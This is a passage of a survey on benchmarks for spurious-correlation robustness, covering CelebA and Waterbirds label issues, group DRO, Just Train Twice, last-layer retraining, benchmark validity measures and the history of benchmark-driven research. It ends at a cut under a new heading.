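A network can do very well on Waterbirds using only the background, but on CelebA it has to use the hair, and gender matters only when the hair colour is unclear.

To see how much it matters, let $r$ be how many times more likely the visible hair would be on a blond person than on someone who isn't blond. A classifier that aims for the best average accuracy should answer "blond" when $r$ exceeds the ratio of non-blond to blond people of that gender. That threshold is 71,629 / 22,880 ≈ 3.1 for women and 66,874 / 1,387 ≈ 48 for men. Changing the weights of the training images changes the thresholds:

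| Training data | Threshold for women | Threshold for men |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 3.1 | 48 |
| Both hair classes weighted equally | 0.55 | 8.4 |
| All four groups weighted equally | 1 | 1 |

Because blond people are rare, a classifier with no information about gender would use a threshold of 5.7 for everyone. Blond men are therefore classified badly for two separate reasons, ordinary class imbalance and the classifier's reliance on gender. Weighting the two hair classes equally lowers the threshold for men almost sixfold without any gender labels, but it is still 15 times as high as the threshold for women. A method can thus raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA by predicting "blond" more often, while relying on gender as much as before.

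Some researchers have changed the dataset to remove this ambiguity. *HSFM* (2026) includes a version called CelebA\*, with 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men and 100 each of the other two groups. Both classes are the same size, and gender alone predicts hair colour 98% of the time, which makes the test much more like Waterbirds.

### Simple balancing against special methods

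In the original comparison, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for ERM, 83.3% for sampling the four groups equally often and 88.9% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% with ERM to 92.9% with either other method. On the test set, group DRO correctly classified about 74 more of the blond men than ERM did, but made about 400 more errors overall.

Idrissi and colleagues asked how much of such gains needs a special method. They compared ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice with four ways of balancing the data. Reweighting draws images from the small classes or groups more often, while subsampling throws away images from the large ones until all are the same size. Each method got 50 random settings, run five times each, and worst-group accuracy on the validation set decided which setting to keep. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent:

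| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 51.2 | 64.9 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
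| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

Group DRO's lead over ERM on CelebA shrank from 41 points to 7, mostly because ERM improved by 32 points. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, whereas Sagawa and colleagues fixed the batch size and used one learning rate for each penalty strength. As in DomainBed, careful tuning of the baseline removed most of group DRO's advantage.

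Group subsampling did nearly as well as group DRO on CelebA while training on only 5,548 images (1,387 from each of the four groups), or 3.4% of the data. On Waterbirds, it had the highest score in the table with only 224 images. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods don't make good use of all the data.

Subsampling also depends less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling, compared with 12 for group reweighting and 10 for group DRO. Deleting images changes what the network has to fit, whereas reweighting has little effect once every training loss is near zero.

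Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Class reweighting, which trains without them, scored an average of 4.3 points lower than group DRO. Choosing models by average validation accuracy, which also needs no group labels, lowered the two methods' scores by 13 and 15 points.

### What 180 photographs can show

CelebA is a large dataset, but it has only 180 photographs of blond men in its test set and 182 in its validation set. Waterbirds has a much smaller training set but more than 600 test images of waterbirds on land. In CelebA's test set, each photograph of a blond man accounts for 0.56 points of worst-group accuracy, so group DRO's lead of 1.3 points over group subsampling amounts to two or three photographs.

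Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error of group DRO's score at 2.3 points. They treated the photographs as independent, but CelebA has about twenty pictures of each celebrity, so the 180 photographs may show far fewer than 180 men. A network that misclassifies a man's hair colour in one picture may well do the same in most of his others.

### Errors in the labels

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The two labellers disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about gender on 23. The team also found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph, sometimes with different editing. CelebA's labels for blond hair conflicted in 112 of these pairs, so a classifier that gives both copies in such a pair the same answer is marked wrong on one of them. Of the 1,606 images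 in the pairs that were labelled blond, 7% had a copy that was not.

Blond hair and gender, the two attributes in the robustness test, are still among CelebA's more accurately labeled ones. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people checked 100 images per attribute and agreed with 94% of the labels for blond hair and all of those for gender, compared with 85% over all 40 attributes. The sample was small, and the paper treats these figures only as indicators. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimates that about 30,000 CelebA images are mislabeled, but this has little bearing on the robustness test because it also counts errors in other attributes, such as having no beard.

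But even rare errors can matter in a small group. When Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labeled male, they judged 21 wrong, or 4.2%. At that rate, about 2,900 of the 68,261 training images labeled male would show women. If those women were blond as often as the other women, about 700 of the 1,387 "blond men" would be women. This estimate is probably too high, because a labeler is presumably less likely to mistake a woman with long blond hair for a man, and the check for *MAAD-Face* found no gender errors. But both audits drew their samples by attribute, so they can't show how many of the blond men are mislabeled. The test set has 180 images labeled as blond men, so someone could check all of them by eye.

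The direction of the effect is clearer. A network that relies on gender would easily classify a blond woman mislabelled as male, so these errors raise ERM's worst-group accuracy and make its reliance on gender look smaller. Wrong hair labels lower the score of a network that judges hair colour correctly.

Group DRO can still improve worst-group accuracy when its groups are imprecise. Sagawa and colleagues trained it with lipstick labels in place of gender labels and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

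### The objection to the gender label

Bell and colleagues object to CelebA for reasons that better labeling would not resolve. An outside annotator decided each person's gender from a photograph and had only two options. Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark built on this attribute reinforces views about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and they write that "CelebA should not be used for benchmarking". CelebA scored well on the validity tests in the same paper, and they don't claim that it measures badly.

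One reply is that researchers need some record of gender to find out whether a model works worse for men than for women. This is a good reason to include gender labels in an audit of a medical or hiring system, where the people affected could often state their own gender. It is a weaker reason to include them in hair colour classification, which researchers use only as a stand-in for problems that matter more.

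Defenders of CelebA can also point to three practical advantages. Its photographs are real, with natural variation in pose and lighting and no cut edges around a pasted object. It has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds. Many researchers have reported results on the blond-hair test, so anyone with a new method can compare it with older ones.

The first two advantages don't depend on gender. CelebA has 38 other attributes, and researchers could look for a suitable pair among those that people label consistently. Wu and colleagues' annotators, for example, disagreed about eyeglasses in only 3 of 1,000 images. Comparability is the only advantage that requires hair and gender, and it is weaker than it seems, because ERM scores 47.8% in one paper and 79.7% in another. Researchers who study face attributes for their own sake have had less choice. Speth and Hand, in *Automated Label Noise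 Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, complain that their field has no other large dataset and so relies too heavily on CelebA.

### MultiNLI, another borrowed dataset

MultiNLI, in which models judge how two sentences relate, was also created for another purpose, to test how well models understand sentences. Sagawa and colleagues used it because earlier work had found that contradictions in such crowdsourced data often contain negation words. They marked every pair whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which gave six groups. The smallest has 1,521 training pairs, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

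The official test labels for MultiNLI were not public, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the available data and made their own split, with 30% for testing. The smallest group in that test set has roughly 900 sentence pairs, five times the number of blond men in CelebA's test set.

Negation is a strong cue but a rare one. Only 7% of the pairs have a negation word, and 76% of those are contradictions. Idrissi and colleagues think this is why balancing reached only 69.6% here, against 78.0% for group DRO. Group subsampling removes the correlation completely but keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, and a model needs many examples to learn what sentences mean. Reweighting has a similar effect when training lasts only a few passes, because the model sees the rare pairs repeatedly and never sees many of the common ones. Group DRO can limit the extra weight on rare groups to what their losses require.

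MultiNLI is the only one of the four datasets on which group DRO clearly beat balancing. Averaged over the other three, group subsampling was ahead by about a point. But MultiNLI failed one of Bell and colleagues' validity tests, which they attribute to its being used for a purpose it was not made for. If they are right, the best evidence for group DRO over simple balancing comes from a dataset that is a poor test of spurious correlations. The 8-point gain is still useful to anyone who needs a language model to handle rare kinds of sentence, whether or not a spurious correlation makes them hard.

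## Which method is best, and whether the benchmarks agree

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and those labels are expensive. For online comments, someone has to mark every demographic group that each comment mentions. So after 2019, researchers working on Waterbirds and CelebA tried to match group DRO's scores with fewer labels.

### Just Train Twice

A network that stops training early gets most common examples right and many of the rare ones wrong, so its mistakes can serve as rough group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a method:

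1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies (the "error set").
3. Repeat each example in the error set many times in the training data, and keep all other examples once.
4. Train a second network with ERM on the enlarged data, and use only this one.

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across these two datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

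The error set is a cruder stand-in for group labels than one would guess from these scores. On Waterbirds, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only a fifth of the set. Going by the published rates, more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background supports the right answer. On CelebA, about three quarters of the set was blond women. Liu and colleagues suspect that the waterbirds on water and the blond women are there because waterbirds and blond people are the rarer classes. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while swapping every image in the set for another from the same group barely changed the accuracy.

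Just Train Twice works partly by giving the rare class more weight, but on CelebA, giving it more weight doesn't necessarily make a network rely less on gender.

The method uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires them. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Plain ERM tuned with the labels scored higher on both, so the validation labels improved worst-group accuracy more than the second round of training did. The method needs few of these labels, although someone still has to know which correlation to label. With 119 labeled validation images, it still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%.

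### Retraining only the last layer

The networks in these experiments turn each image into 2,048 numbers, the features, and their last layer adds the features up with a weight for each. A network that is misled by backgrounds may have learned poor features for birds, or it may have learned good ones and given them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two by testing ERM networks on the same birds against plain gray. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent:

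| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% (standard Waterbirds) | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The standard network recognized birds on gray almost as well as a network that had never seen a background. Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background did so. The problem was therefore mostly in the weights. (Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which supports the additive model that Alavi used to explain the Whac-a-Mole effect.)

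Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only those weights:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary training data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Build a balanced dataset from the validation data by keeping all of the smallest group and equally many random images from each other group. On Waterbirds this gives about 500 images.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these images.
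5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random images, and average the weights.

With labels $y_i$ coded as +1 or −1 and frozen features $f(x_i)$, step 4 finds the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot f(x_i)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the usual loss for a two-class linear classifier. The second penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which matters when there are four times as many features as images. Adding the penalty raised DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. On CelebA, DFR with the penalty reached 88.3%. DFR also works with a poor starting network. One with a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% reached 88.0% after it was given a new last layer.

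### Where the right features came from

DFR's lesson is that ordinary training had already learned the right features. Before that, many researchers had assumed that a robust network needs different training from the start. How far the lesson holds depends on what "ordinary training" includes, because all of these networks began with weights from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues tried DFR with and without that start, and report these worst-group accuracies:

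| Where the network learned its features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark's training data | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The benchmark's training data only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet. A network never trained on the dataset's 4,795 images did nearly as well as the best one, while a network trained only on those images did badly. CelebA is much better evidence for the lesson. A network trained from scratch on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and training a new last layer raised it to 85.0%.

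The features that a new last layer needs can also be missing. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a car or truck below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network may compute a useful feature and discard it before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several of the standard benchmarks.

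### Group labels in the validation set

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR's scores with published scores for other methods, and their comparison also shows how each method used its labels. SSA (Spread Spurious Attribute) uses the labeled validation images to guess which group each training image belongs to.

| Method | Group labels in training data | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
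|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | None | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| SSA | No | Tuning and training | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| DFR | No | Tuning and training | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | Tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 |

DFR seems to match group DRO with far fewer labels, but it uses more examples of waterbirds on land, the group that determines the score. Because the Waterbirds validation set is evenly mixed, DFR's 500 balanced images include roughly 125 of these examples, whereas group DRO has only the 56 in the training set.

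These validation images are valuable even without the Waterbirds training set. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on only the balanced validation images, and it reached 89.3%, higher than Just Train Twice.

A fairer comparison with group DRO takes DFR's balanced images from the training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA. The paper's explanation is that a network produces different features for images it has already fitted than for new ones. When the rare groups were kept out of the first stage and used only for the last layer, DFR reached 89.9% and 89.0%, about the same as group DRO with the same data.

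Kirichenko and colleagues reasonably defend using the validation labels by arguing that nearly every method already needs them for tuning, and that someone who has them should train on them too.

By this point, scores on these two datasets barely separated the leading methods. SSA, group DRO and DFR are within 1.5 points of each other on CelebA, a difference of about three of the 180 test photographs of blond men. DFR also leads group DRO by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, where the three mislabeled species can change scores by several times that much.

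### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues ran 20 methods on 12 datasets to see whether the gains extend beyond the usual benchmarks. Six of the datasets contain images, two contain text, three contain chest X-rays and one contains clinical notes. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings and ran the best one three times. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models.

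Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift, including *spurious correlation*. In *attribute imbalance*, some attribute values are rare regardless of the label, and in *class imbalance*, some labels are rare. In *attribute generalization*, the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training. Real datasets mix these kinds (Waterbirds has the first three), so they sorted each dataset by its dominant kind.

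With no group labels in training or validation, the methods consistently beat ERM on spurious correlations and class imbalance. They brought little improvement on attribute imbalance and tended to do worse than ERM on attribute generalization.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data either while the network learned its features or only while it learned its last layer. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM:

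| Balanced data used for | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Retraining the last layer, as DFR does, therefore helps with two of the four kinds of shift. It doesn't help when attribute values are rare or absent, presumably because the network never learned the necessary features.

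DFR had the highest average over the twelve datasets, 66.2%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training (ERM). Just Train Twice had closed 75% of the gap in its original paper, but without group labels for tuning it averaged 60.1%, about the same as ERM, and on CelebA it was 9 points below ERM.

DFR's first place depends on Waterbirds. The runner-up, CRT, averaged 66.1% and also retrains the last layer, using training data balanced by class. DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and CRT scored 76.3%, but CRT is about a point ahead over the other eleven datasets. The evenly mixed validation set may explain DFR's lead on Waterbirds. If Yang and colleagues followed the original method and retrained on validation images, DFR was trained on images without the misleading correlation, even without group labels.

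### Best on Waterbirds, second worst on NICO++

If benchmarks measure the same ability, methods that do well on one should do well on the others. Bell and colleagues checked this using results from the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. NICO++ is a dataset of animals, plants and objects in settings such as grass, water and dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. The results published with *WILDS* showed similar disagreement.

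Bell and colleagues rule out the explanation that one of the benchmarks is too easy to separate the methods, because scores vary about equally on both (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points). But chance can also produce variation, and there are signs of this on NICO++. Its 60 classes and six settings divide 17,483 test images into about 360 groups, so the worst group can be tiny. Several methods in Yang and colleagues' tables score exactly 33.3% or 25.0% on it, with no variation between runs. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which are the averages three runs would give if each scored either one third or two fifths. Neighboring methods would then differ in the score of only one run.

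The ranking also changes from table to table. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, DFR is the best method on both Waterbirds and NICO++. Across the table's 17 methods, the correlation between the two datasets is about 0.4, but it drops to −0.1 without DFR. Between Waterbirds and CelebA it is about 0.3. So the "best on one, second worst on the other" pattern does not hold in every table, but a method's rank on one of these datasets is still a poor predictor of its rank on another.

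### Three requirements for a benchmark

Researchers commonly respond to such conflicts by averaging over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues object that some benchmarks may not measure resistance to spurious correlations at all, and averaging them in only blurs the result. They propose three requirements:

- **ERM failure.** An ERM model should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
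- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree with benchmarks that pose a similar problem, and agree less with ones that don't.

The last requirement calls for a measure of similarity. A common choice is the mutual information between attribute and label, which captures how strongly the two are correlated in the data but not how easily a model can *use* the correlation. If every background in Waterbirds were replaced with pure noise, the labels and background annotations would be as correlated as before, but no network could exploit the correlation.

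Bell and colleagues therefore train two models. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary one, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ weights each training example by the inverse of its group's size, which takes away the incentive to use the spurious feature. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels $Y$ for the images $X$ in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})} .$$

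Suppose the worst group has three images. The ERM model gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the reweighted model gives them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The logarithms of the three ratios are 1.39, 0.59 and 1.79, which average 1.26. The formula as written adds the logarithms, but the published values are presumably averages, since they are all below 3 and real groups have hundreds of images. A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty, and a $K$ near zero means that reweighting makes almost no difference.

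$K$ changed as intended on altered versions of the data. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation or covered the birds in noise, and fell when they covered the backgrounds in noise. Computing $K$ with group DRO instead of the reweighted model gave almost the same values (correlation 0.97).

For each benchmark, they then fitted a line to show how fast its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows. The steepness of the line is the convergent validity score. These are the results for most of the benchmarks:

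| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
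| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests. ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs meant for studying backgrounds, fails all three. It has no background annotations here, so its groups are just its nine classes, and ERM does about equally well on each. MultiNLI passes the first two tests and fails the last.

The evidence behind MultiNLI's score of −0.04 is weak. Bell and colleagues warn that $K$ depends on the type of model, so a value from a language model isn't comparable with one from an image network. But CivilComments is the only other language benchmark in the study, and one comparison isn't enough to fit a line. MultiNLI's score and CivilComments' passing score must therefore both rest on the comparisons with image datasets that Bell and colleagues advise against. The doubt about MultiNLI matters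 for group DRO, which beat simple balancing most clearly on that dataset.

### A near-copy among the comparisons

Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the Waterbirds scripts, keeping the birds and the group sizes but replacing land and water with city streets and farmland, so it is not an independent benchmark. They used it to check their method, which should rate the two datasets alike, and does. But treating this agreement as evidence for Waterbirds is close to circular. Both datasets share any quirks that come from pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they would agree even if neither's results applied to real photographs.

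Bell and colleagues don't report Waterbirds' score without Citybirds, but the $K$ values can be used to estimate how much that one comparison could change the line's slope. Each additional 0.1 in the correlation between the two datasets adds roughly 0.03 to Waterbirds' score. If the shared recipe inflated their correlation by 0.4, it would account for about 0.1 of the 0.41. Waterbirds would then score about as well as CivilComments and would probably still pass, but it would no longer rank first.

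The best method differs even between Waterbirds and Citybirds, which are near-copies with different backgrounds. In Bell and colleagues' runs, the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which trains on blends of images from different groups. It reached 87.0%, and reweighting reached 86.7%. On Citybirds, reweighting reached 90.5% and LISA 88.5%. If changing the backgrounds can change the best method, a lead of a point or two on Waterbirds is a very weak reason to choose a method.

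### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues also suggest a use for $K$. Someone with a new dataset should compute its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the nearest value, and use whichever method does best there. They tried this on seven benchmarks, treating each in turn as the new dataset, and on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. They compared it with picking the method that has the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over the valid ones only (sampling all groups equally often). The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent:

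| New dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |

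The closest benchmark gave the best result in five of eight cases. One of the five was a tie, on NICO++, and another was Waterbirds, whose closest benchmark was Citybirds. The other three wins were by less than half a point. On MetaShift, the recipe scored almost 8 points lower than equal sampling.

Averaged over the eight datasets, the recipe scores 71.8%, group DRO 71.5% and equal sampling 72.3%. On these averages, the best single rule is to sample the groups equally, which doesn't require computing $K$. MetaShift determines that result, as one bad case can when there are only eight datasets. $K$ is more convincing as a description of what makes a benchmark hard than as a guide to choosing a method.

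### Harder data

Waterbirds and CelebA left little room for improvement, so some researchers built harder tests. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They had a second model caption each picture and discarded those whose captions didn't mention a dog.

In the one-to-one version, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one training domain and 87% in the other. At test, no breed appears on a background it had in training, and in the hardest form each breed appears on one that was paired with another breed in training. The many-to-many version ties pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In its hardest form, bulldogs and dachshunds are always on a beach or in snow during training, while labradors and corgis are always in mountains or desert,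 and at test the two pairs swap backgrounds. On the hardest form of either version, a classifier that used only the background would get every test image wrong.

No method exceeded 70% on the hardest split, even with a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. With a smaller pretrained network, Lynch and colleagues measured these test accuracies:

| Method | Hard one-to-one | Hard many-to-many | Average of all six versions |
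|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7 | 47.0 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 60.9 | 52.8 | 63.5 |
| IRM | 63.8 | 44.5 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 72.2 | 56.5 | 70.8 |
| MMD-AAE | 72.6 | 58.3 | 71.9 |

These results nearly reverse the earlier ones. Group DRO was strong on Waterbirds but hardly improves on ERM here, because no training image shows a breed on its test background, so there is no rare group to give more weight. CORAL and MMD-AAE, which match features across domains, gain 8 to 9 points, although CORAL only tied with ERM in DomainBed. Feature matching seems to help when the correlation actually reverses. However, Lynch and colleagues used ERM's accuracy to decide which combinations of breeds and backgrounds to call easy or hard. Picking combinations because ERM does badly on them makes other methods look better.

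Joshi and colleagues released the SpuCo benchmark and a more realistic dataset in the same year. According to Bell and colleagues, Joshi's group found ERM surprisingly robust once it had enough tuning, a result closer to DomainBed's.

Small datasets are difficult in a different way. For *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender cut most of their datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images. A misleading feature matched the label up to 98% of the time, which left as few as 8 training and 2 validation images in the rarest groups. They compared group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions, on tasks including tumor detection and ovarian follicle classification.

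The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. CFKD alters an image just enough to change the model's answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has also changed. If the class hasn't changed, the model was using a misleading feature, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

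The comparison favored CFKD because its teacher, a human expert or an unbiased model, supplies information that DFR and group DRO don't get. It also favored CFKD because all the networks started from random weights, the condition under which DFR had reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so a replication by another team would be useful.

Tuning is difficult whichever method is best. Delzer and Bender tried to replace hand-made group labels with an automatic tool that clusters explanations of the model's decisions, but it worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. Even with perfect labels, accuracy on a group of two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing settings by worst-group accuracy, as nearly all of these methods do, is close to guesswork.

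## Why researchers kept using the same few datasets

By 2023 researchers had harder tests such as Spawrious, but Waterbirds and CelebA stayed in use. Bell and colleagues described them as popular benchmarks in 2024, and Alavi was still running new experiments on Waterbirds in 2026. Part of the reason is that machine learning researchers had long judged new methods by their scores on shared datasets, even before robustness research began, and scores are easiest to compare on a dataset that many people have already used.

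### How scores became the standard of proof

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this habit to a funding problem. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI research and analyzed 90,000 papers. For decades, the US military's research agency, DARPA, gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. The researchers demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or a simulated world of blocks, and assumed they would also work on larger problems. They rarely did, and much of the funding disappeared in the late 1980s.

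In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA, proposed holding competitions. Teams would transcribe the same unseen speech recordings, the most accurate team would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. In the first competition, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. It won clearly the next year, against a larger field. Counting correctly transcribed words is a crude measure because it ignores which words matter, but it settled a years-long dispute over which approach was better.

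Benchmarking spread, and in 1993 researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST as a public benchmark. According to Koch and Peterson, a top benchmark score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning venues. A researcher's safest career choice is then to make a small change to the current leading method. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which gives high yields but little variety.

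Koch and Peterson describe deep learning as a monoculture. In their counts, papers on neural networks multiply from 2013, while work on other methods stays flat. The counts can't isolate the effect of benchmarking, because faster chips and larger datasets became available around the same time, and Koch and Peterson attribute much of the growth to these. Their history explains why a robustness paper needs a table of scores, but not why the table so often includes Waterbirds.

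### Borrowed datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured which datasets researchers use. (Bernard Koch led both of these studies. The Koh of *WILDS* is someone else.) Their data came from Papers With Code, an online catalog that linked papers to datasets, and covered 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers. They sorted the papers by task, such as face recognition, and measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$, and a task has $n$ datasets with an average of $\bar{x}$ uses, then

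$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}} .$$

Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a value of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if they accounted for 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the uses. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

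They also counted how often researchers borrow datasets that others made for a different task. The figures are percentages for the median task:

| Kind of task | Use that goes to borrowed datasets | Datasets in use that were made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| Computer vision | 71.9 | 53.3 |
| Methods | 74.1 | 52.6 |
| Language | 27.4 | 76.0 |

In a typical task in the "methods" row, which includes domain adaptation, researchers had made more than half of the datasets specifically for that task, but about three quarters of the use went to datasets made for other tasks. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses.

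The robustness datasets fit the pattern of borrowing, since researchers adapted the digits, birds, faces and sentence pairs from datasets made for other purposes. But the percentages come from a catalog filled in by volunteers and automatic keyword searches, and they describe machine learning as a whole, so applying them to robustness research is an inference. The papers on Just Train Twice, DFR and simple balancing all used both Waterbirds and CelebA, as did the large comparisons by Yang's and Bell's teams. This is a rougher sign of concentration, and these papers are not a random sample.

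Koch and colleagues give two reasons why concentrating on a few datasets can be healthy. Researchers need to work on the same benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and some data, such as medical records, are available to only a few institutions. Only the first reason applies to Waterbirds. Its wrong labels were found because other teams kept working with it, but anyone could have built it from the two public image collections.

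Researchers can also keep using a dataset long after they have lost interest in its original subject. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the example of a diabetes dataset collected from the Pima people, a Native American community. Researchers have used it thousands of times as a toy classification task, although the community saw no significant decrease in diabetes from taking part in the research.

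### The benchmark lottery

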